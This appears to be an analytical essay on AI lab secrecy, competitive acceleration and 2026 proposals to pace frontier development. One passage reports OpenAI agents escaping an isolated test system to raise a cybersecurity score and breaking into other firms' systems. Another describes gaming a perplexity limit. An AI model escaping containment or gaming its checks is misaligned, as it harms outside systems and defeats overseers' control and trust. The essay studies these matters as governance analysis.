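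Google DeepMind tightened its rules on publishing research in 2025. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) summarises a Financial Times report based on interviews with seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. The new rules included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, and Fortune (2026) describes the purpose as keeping competitors from benefiting. OpenAI's forecasters had likewise suggested holding GPT-4 back for six more months, but delaying papers was far less of a sacrifice for DeepMind than delaying a product would have been.

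The chief executive of Iris.ai, a European startup, complained that DeepMind's rules would stifle innovation. Someone worried about acceleration risk would see slower innovation at other companies as the purpose of such rules. The two would disagree about whether the field is moving too fast, but DeepMind did not need to take a side to protect its business.

Anthropic's February 2026 statement on copying through model outputs is another example, and it gives more detail about a rival's response to a release than OpenAI did for GPT-4. But Anthropic was describing what it regarded as an attack on its models, and did not estimate how its own lawful sales and announcements affected other companies' plans.

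Secrecy makes methods and outputs harder to copy, but it doesn't stop customers from switching to a better model or rivals from cutting their testing to keep up. Researchers can also take their knowledge with them when they leave. Zeki, which tracks where AI researchers move, found that 60% of the people who left DeepMind over 12 months went to three competitors (25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI), Fortune reports. Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to scientists. If so, rules meant to keep knowledge inside the company could have led some researchers to take it elsewhere.

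Companies kept the measures that also protect their profits and gave much less attention to delay and quiet launches, which reduce their sales. This pattern is well documented. No company has described secrecy as a substitute for the assessments, so the claim that it replaced them is an inference.

### How strong the evidence is for each explanation

The explanations can all be partly true, but the evidence for them differs greatly. The table ranks them from best to worst supported.

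| Explanation | Evidence in its favour | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks rate single models | Public documents, with matching dates and similar designs at several companies | That staff left acceleration out because it had no threshold |
| Waiting is costly and unfollowed advice is embarrassing | Criticism of OpenAI in 2023, the dispute with Toner, accounts by former staff | That these pressures affected any decision about acceleration forecasts |
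| Concern moved into trade secrecy | Documented restrictions at three companies | That secrecy took the place of assessment |
| The people left | Dated departures and the closure of a team | That they would have repeated the work |
| Gradual release is safer | A clear public statement by Altman | That the argument persuaded OpenAI to stop, although it predates the GPT-4 card |
| One more release matters little | One remark by Amodei about 2023 | That managers believed it, despite the reactions to R1 and Gemini 3 |

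The two best-supported explanations complement each other. A framework specifies which results staff have to publish, and fear of criticism discourages them from volunteering others. Together, these would explain OpenAI's silence after 2023 and the absence of such assessments elsewhere. If so, a small change in the rules could bring the assessments back, because a company that had to publish a forecast for every major launch would not look worse than its competitors for doing so.

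### Assessments that outsiders can't see

Companies may still be assessing acceleration in private. OpenAI's staff delayed the GPT-3 paper partly because of its possible effect on the field, and outsiders learned this only from later interviews. A developer planning a launch has commercial reasons to predict how competitors will respond, and AI forecasters have made such predictions easy to get. But a strategy team may predict how soon Google will match a model's price without considering whether Google will test its next model less carefully.

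Former employees are the most likely source of information, but until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing their shares. Kokotajlo refused, and told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI later changed the policy and let him keep his shares. He would prefer regulation that required companies to be open about the important facts, and sees whistleblowers as a last resort where no such regulation exists. He has also called for a secure channel through which employees could legally talk to a government agency about what their company is doing. Employees could use it to report an unpublished acceleration forecast without revealing the launch plan to competitors.

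## 2026: delayed models and proposals for a common pace

In 2026 the leading developers began to argue in public about how fast the whole field should move. Anthropic postponed training its next model, OpenAI paused training after a security breach, and both proposed limits for every lab. Their stated reasons mostly concerned the danger of their own models or how quickly AI was taking over AI research. They mentioned rivals mainly to explain why no company could slow down alone.

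### Anthropic's new scaling policy

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to stop developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI.

Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on without strong ones, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic did not think this had happened yet, but considered it likely enough to prepare for. The policy now separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever others do from stricter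 ones that it recommends to the whole industry but won't promise to follow alone.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors. In the first, it has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. It will then hold back development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

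For now, Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

These promises do not cover a close race in which at least one rival is careless, the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for rewriting the policy. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but this did not commit it to pausing. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which appeared in July, still included the appendix on competitors.

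Anthropic's promise to delay while in the lead is also limited in time, because waiting shrinks the lead. If Anthropic were six months ahead and regarded any lead over two months as significant, the promise would lapse after at most four months of waiting. Anthropic would be waiting because of the danger of its own model, and competitors' progress would only determine how long the wait could last. The delay would also postpone whatever rivals might learn from the release, but Anthropic does not give that as a reason.

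The policy does require Anthropic to study its competitors in one case. The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months. If it concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies continuing partly by the risk that other developers' models already pose, it must compare its capabilities and safeguards with theirs. It must also describe any benefits of advancing the frontier. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve the report. Anthropic does not have to describe the corresponding drawback, that advancing the frontier may lead competitors to advance faster too. Adding that would bring the comparison close to an acceleration assessment.

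The rewrite reopened the dispute over Claude 3. In the discussion of Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled many conversations in which Anthropic employees had contrasted the scaling policy, as an explicit commitment, with any vague promises the company might have made about not advancing the frontier. Some employees had said the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to act otherwise. Holden Karnofsky, who defended the new version, replied that he had always expected fundamental changes. He had earlier suggested that such commitments include "escape clauses" for cases where another developer that ignores them is close to building a better model. The critic accepted that Karnofsky had been consistent, but said other employees had never mentioned such a condition.

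### The July letter and Amodei's first essay

By the summer, Anthropic was more worried about AI speeding up its own development. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in June the company wanted AI labs, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors. Recursive self-improvement means each model helps build a better one, which then does the same.

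OpenAI paused training for a different reason, a security breach by its own AI agents. On 21 July it disclosed that the agents, while trying to improve their score on a cybersecurity test, had escaped an isolated test system, reached the internet and broken into other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said on a podcast that developers across the field might have to pace AI so that society had time to prepare for new capabilities.

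A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei and staff of OpenAI, Google and Meta. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported more than 1,200 by the next day. The signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

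OpenAI endorsed the idea in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. It wrote that "AI acceleration for frontier model development" might one day be high enough that the world would need to pace it. In 2023 OpenAI had worried about racing among competitors, but here it used "acceleration" to mean the speed of AI development itself.

In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry together govern the pace of AI, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. He argued that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Axios later reported that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google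 DeepMind, backed the call.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well staff oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. If other labs regularly published the same figures, outsiders could see when one of them sped up, but they would still have to work out whether a competitor's launch was the cause.

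### Anthropic's delays in November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that Anthropic's success could speed up its competitors. Anthropic's strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", is to show that careful practices are possible and use competition for staff and customers to make other companies adopt them. He wrote that this works best for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He said Anthropic had tried to manage this tension for six years and had often given up revenue or part of its lead, but had also made many mistakes.

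Amodei clearly admitted the risk of acceleration, but he did not estimate how much Anthropic had sped up other companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's strategy draws competitors into a race to build superintelligence as well as a race to be careful. Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company can still influence others from behind, though less strongly. To tell whether leading is worthwhile, Anthropic would therefore need to know how much influence it gains by leading and how much faster its rivals move as a result.

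Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security for the model's weights and allow more time to work on its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei considered six weeks very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

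The other measure concerned the speed of AI research. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment and said the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He wants a law to impose a longer wait on all frontier developers, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and to let a qualified agency extend it. The law's four other elements would be risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, and government power to block dangerous training or releases.

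A 60-day wait delays progress by less than 60 days per model, because researchers keep working with the previous one. If research runs at speed *s*₁ with the old model and *s*₂ with the new one, a wait of *W* days costs

*W* × (1 − *s*₁/*s*₂) days.

Waiting periods delay research most when models are improving quickly. For example, if each new model doubles the speed of research, a 60-day wait sets research back 30 days per model, or 120 days over four models. If each new model speeds up research by only 10%, the delay is about five days per model.

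Two groups have estimated the effect with more detailed models.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60 to 90 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 14 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
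| 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week delay to one pre-training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks the last figure is slightly too low. The figure is so small because Anthropic continues its research during the delay. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the extra year or two he had hoped for in September. Both analyses use models from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, so their broad agreement is weaker support than two independent estimates would be.

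In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and wants the race to stop altogether. Lifland is more positive, partly because Anthropic will gain practice with a method that it or a regulator could later extend.

### Limits based on perplexity

Amodei's call in September left open how anyone would measure the pace of AI. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains that OpenAI actually reports the logarithm of perplexity, also called loss. For a text of *N* tokens (words or parts of words), this is

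*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ),

where each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and the sum runs over all *N* tokens. Perplexity itself is *e*^*L*. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. A lower figure means better prediction.

OpenAI tested its models on its own internal source code. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, or a perplexity of about 2.7 if OpenAI used natural logarithms. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), found that log-perplexity across the 13 models in OpenAI's data fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The annual improvement in perplexity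 rose from about 2% to about 14%.

Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman argued more broadly, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that labs would need safeguards before each step up. Altman said the limits could rise as confidence in safety and people's own abilities grew, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

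OpenAI's stated reason was human control over AI. Altman and Brockman said commercial competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

In his post, Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but wrote that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this concern (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The figures may also encourage rivals to invest in better pre-training. A rival that had doubted whether it was worth the money now knows that OpenAI's models have been improving seven times as fast, even if it doesn't know how. OpenAI gave its rivals similar encouragement in 2023, when it showed that it could predict GPT-4's performance before paying for the full training run.

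Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but noted drawbacks that a full pacing scheme based on loss limits would have to offset. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn from feedback on their attempts at tasks, so a limit on loss would give labs a reason to rely more on that stage.

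OpenAI's own models illustrate Kaplan's point that loss misses some gains in capability. Lorica (2026) explains in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A perplexity limit that allowed GPT-4o would also have allowed o3. Lorica also reports Anthropic's other concern, that labs could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models.

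Discoveries of this kind would accumulate unused while a limit was in force. If a company broke the limit, or the labs agreed to lift it, progress could jump almost to where it would have been without the limit. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) therefore argues for limits on research into better training methods as well. It also suggests that today's pre-trained models may already be good enough for further training to turn them into systems that automate AI research.

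Larsen and colleagues also warn that companies could game a perplexity limit. In their extreme example, a company trains a model never to use the letter Z. The model gives any token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, though it might still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick at once but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit because they think the labs could correct its faults over time, provided that a reasonable third party judged compliance. Pachocki did not suggest who that third party should be.

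### What a shared pace could do

A company that waits alone can delay the frontier only by the length of its lead. Suppose the leading lab could release its next model today and its closest rival could release an equally good one in 12 weeks. If the leader waits six weeks, everyone gets six more weeks to prepare, but its lead falls by half. If it waits 20 weeks, the rival's model comes out first, and everyone gets only 12 more weeks. If both labs delay their releases by 20 weeks, everyone gets 20 more weeks and the leader keeps its 12-week lead.

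This is the main argument for a common pace. A common pace also removes much of what a company would gain by continuing while others wait. In 2019, Askell and colleagues identified keeping that advantage small as one of the conditions for cooperation. The labs can't easily arrange a common pace after the race has become critical. Mowshowitz argues that companies and governments need to lay the groundwork early, or they may be unable to coordinate later or have only much worse ways to do it.

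A common pace could also protect the companies that propose it. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. Large developers can absorb the cost of audits and resident evaluators more easily than startups can, and a limit on everyone's pace makes the leader harder to overtake. Amodei's other positions don't fit this charge as well. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than the federal one and companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply. A company seeking only protection would be unlikely to ask for either, although new entrants would still face the added costs.

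It is also unclear how much Anthropic gave up. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the company's shares rose by about 8% in early trading after Amodei's announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not treat the delay as a serious loss. By CSET's standard, a signal of restraint should require a sacrifice. Anthropic did give up some capabilities research. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that it was also moving a significant number of researchers from that work to alignment and safety.

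Foreign competitors present a harder problem. Amodei believes leading US models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, but he thinks the US lead leaves time for reasonable precautions. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the lead allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate an international agreement. The two disagree mostly about how long safety work will take. The United States might manage a one-year slowdown with little help from China, but a domestic law can't provide ten years.

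Any agreement also needs a way to detect cheating. Under a rule that applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities," a company could avoid waiting by improving its model in small steps. Lifland assumes that the rule covers every incremental improvement, but calls this assumption generous. Evaluators inside a company could check which models its researchers were using, and Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a slowdown is hard to sustain because rivals can't see each other's newest capabilities, and evaluators could address that problem too. But they would need the same access at every major developer, including those in China.

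### Rivals in the decisions of 2026

None of these documents appears to estimate how releasing a model changes what rivals do.

| Decision or proposal | Main stated reason | How rivals come into it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy, February | Catastrophic risk from its models | Their progress determines whether Anthropic promises to delay |
| OpenAI's training pause, July | A security breach by its own agents | No stated role |
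| "Pacing the Frontier", July | Speed of automated AI development | Companies need help to slow down together |
| Perplexity limits, November | Understanding and monitoring of AI may not keep up | They would observe the same limits |
| Anthropic's six-week delay, November | Security and alignment of its next model | They make the delay costly |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, November | Speed of AI research | A law would make them wait too |

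A common pace would make some forecasts of rivals' behaviour less important, because a new release could not lead rivals to exceed a limit that applied to every developer. But the limits under discussion apply mainly to training and to the use of AI in research. Anthropic's 14-day wait, for example, does not stop it from selling the new model on the first day. A competitor that was losing customers could still respond by launching a finished model early and cutting its final tests short.
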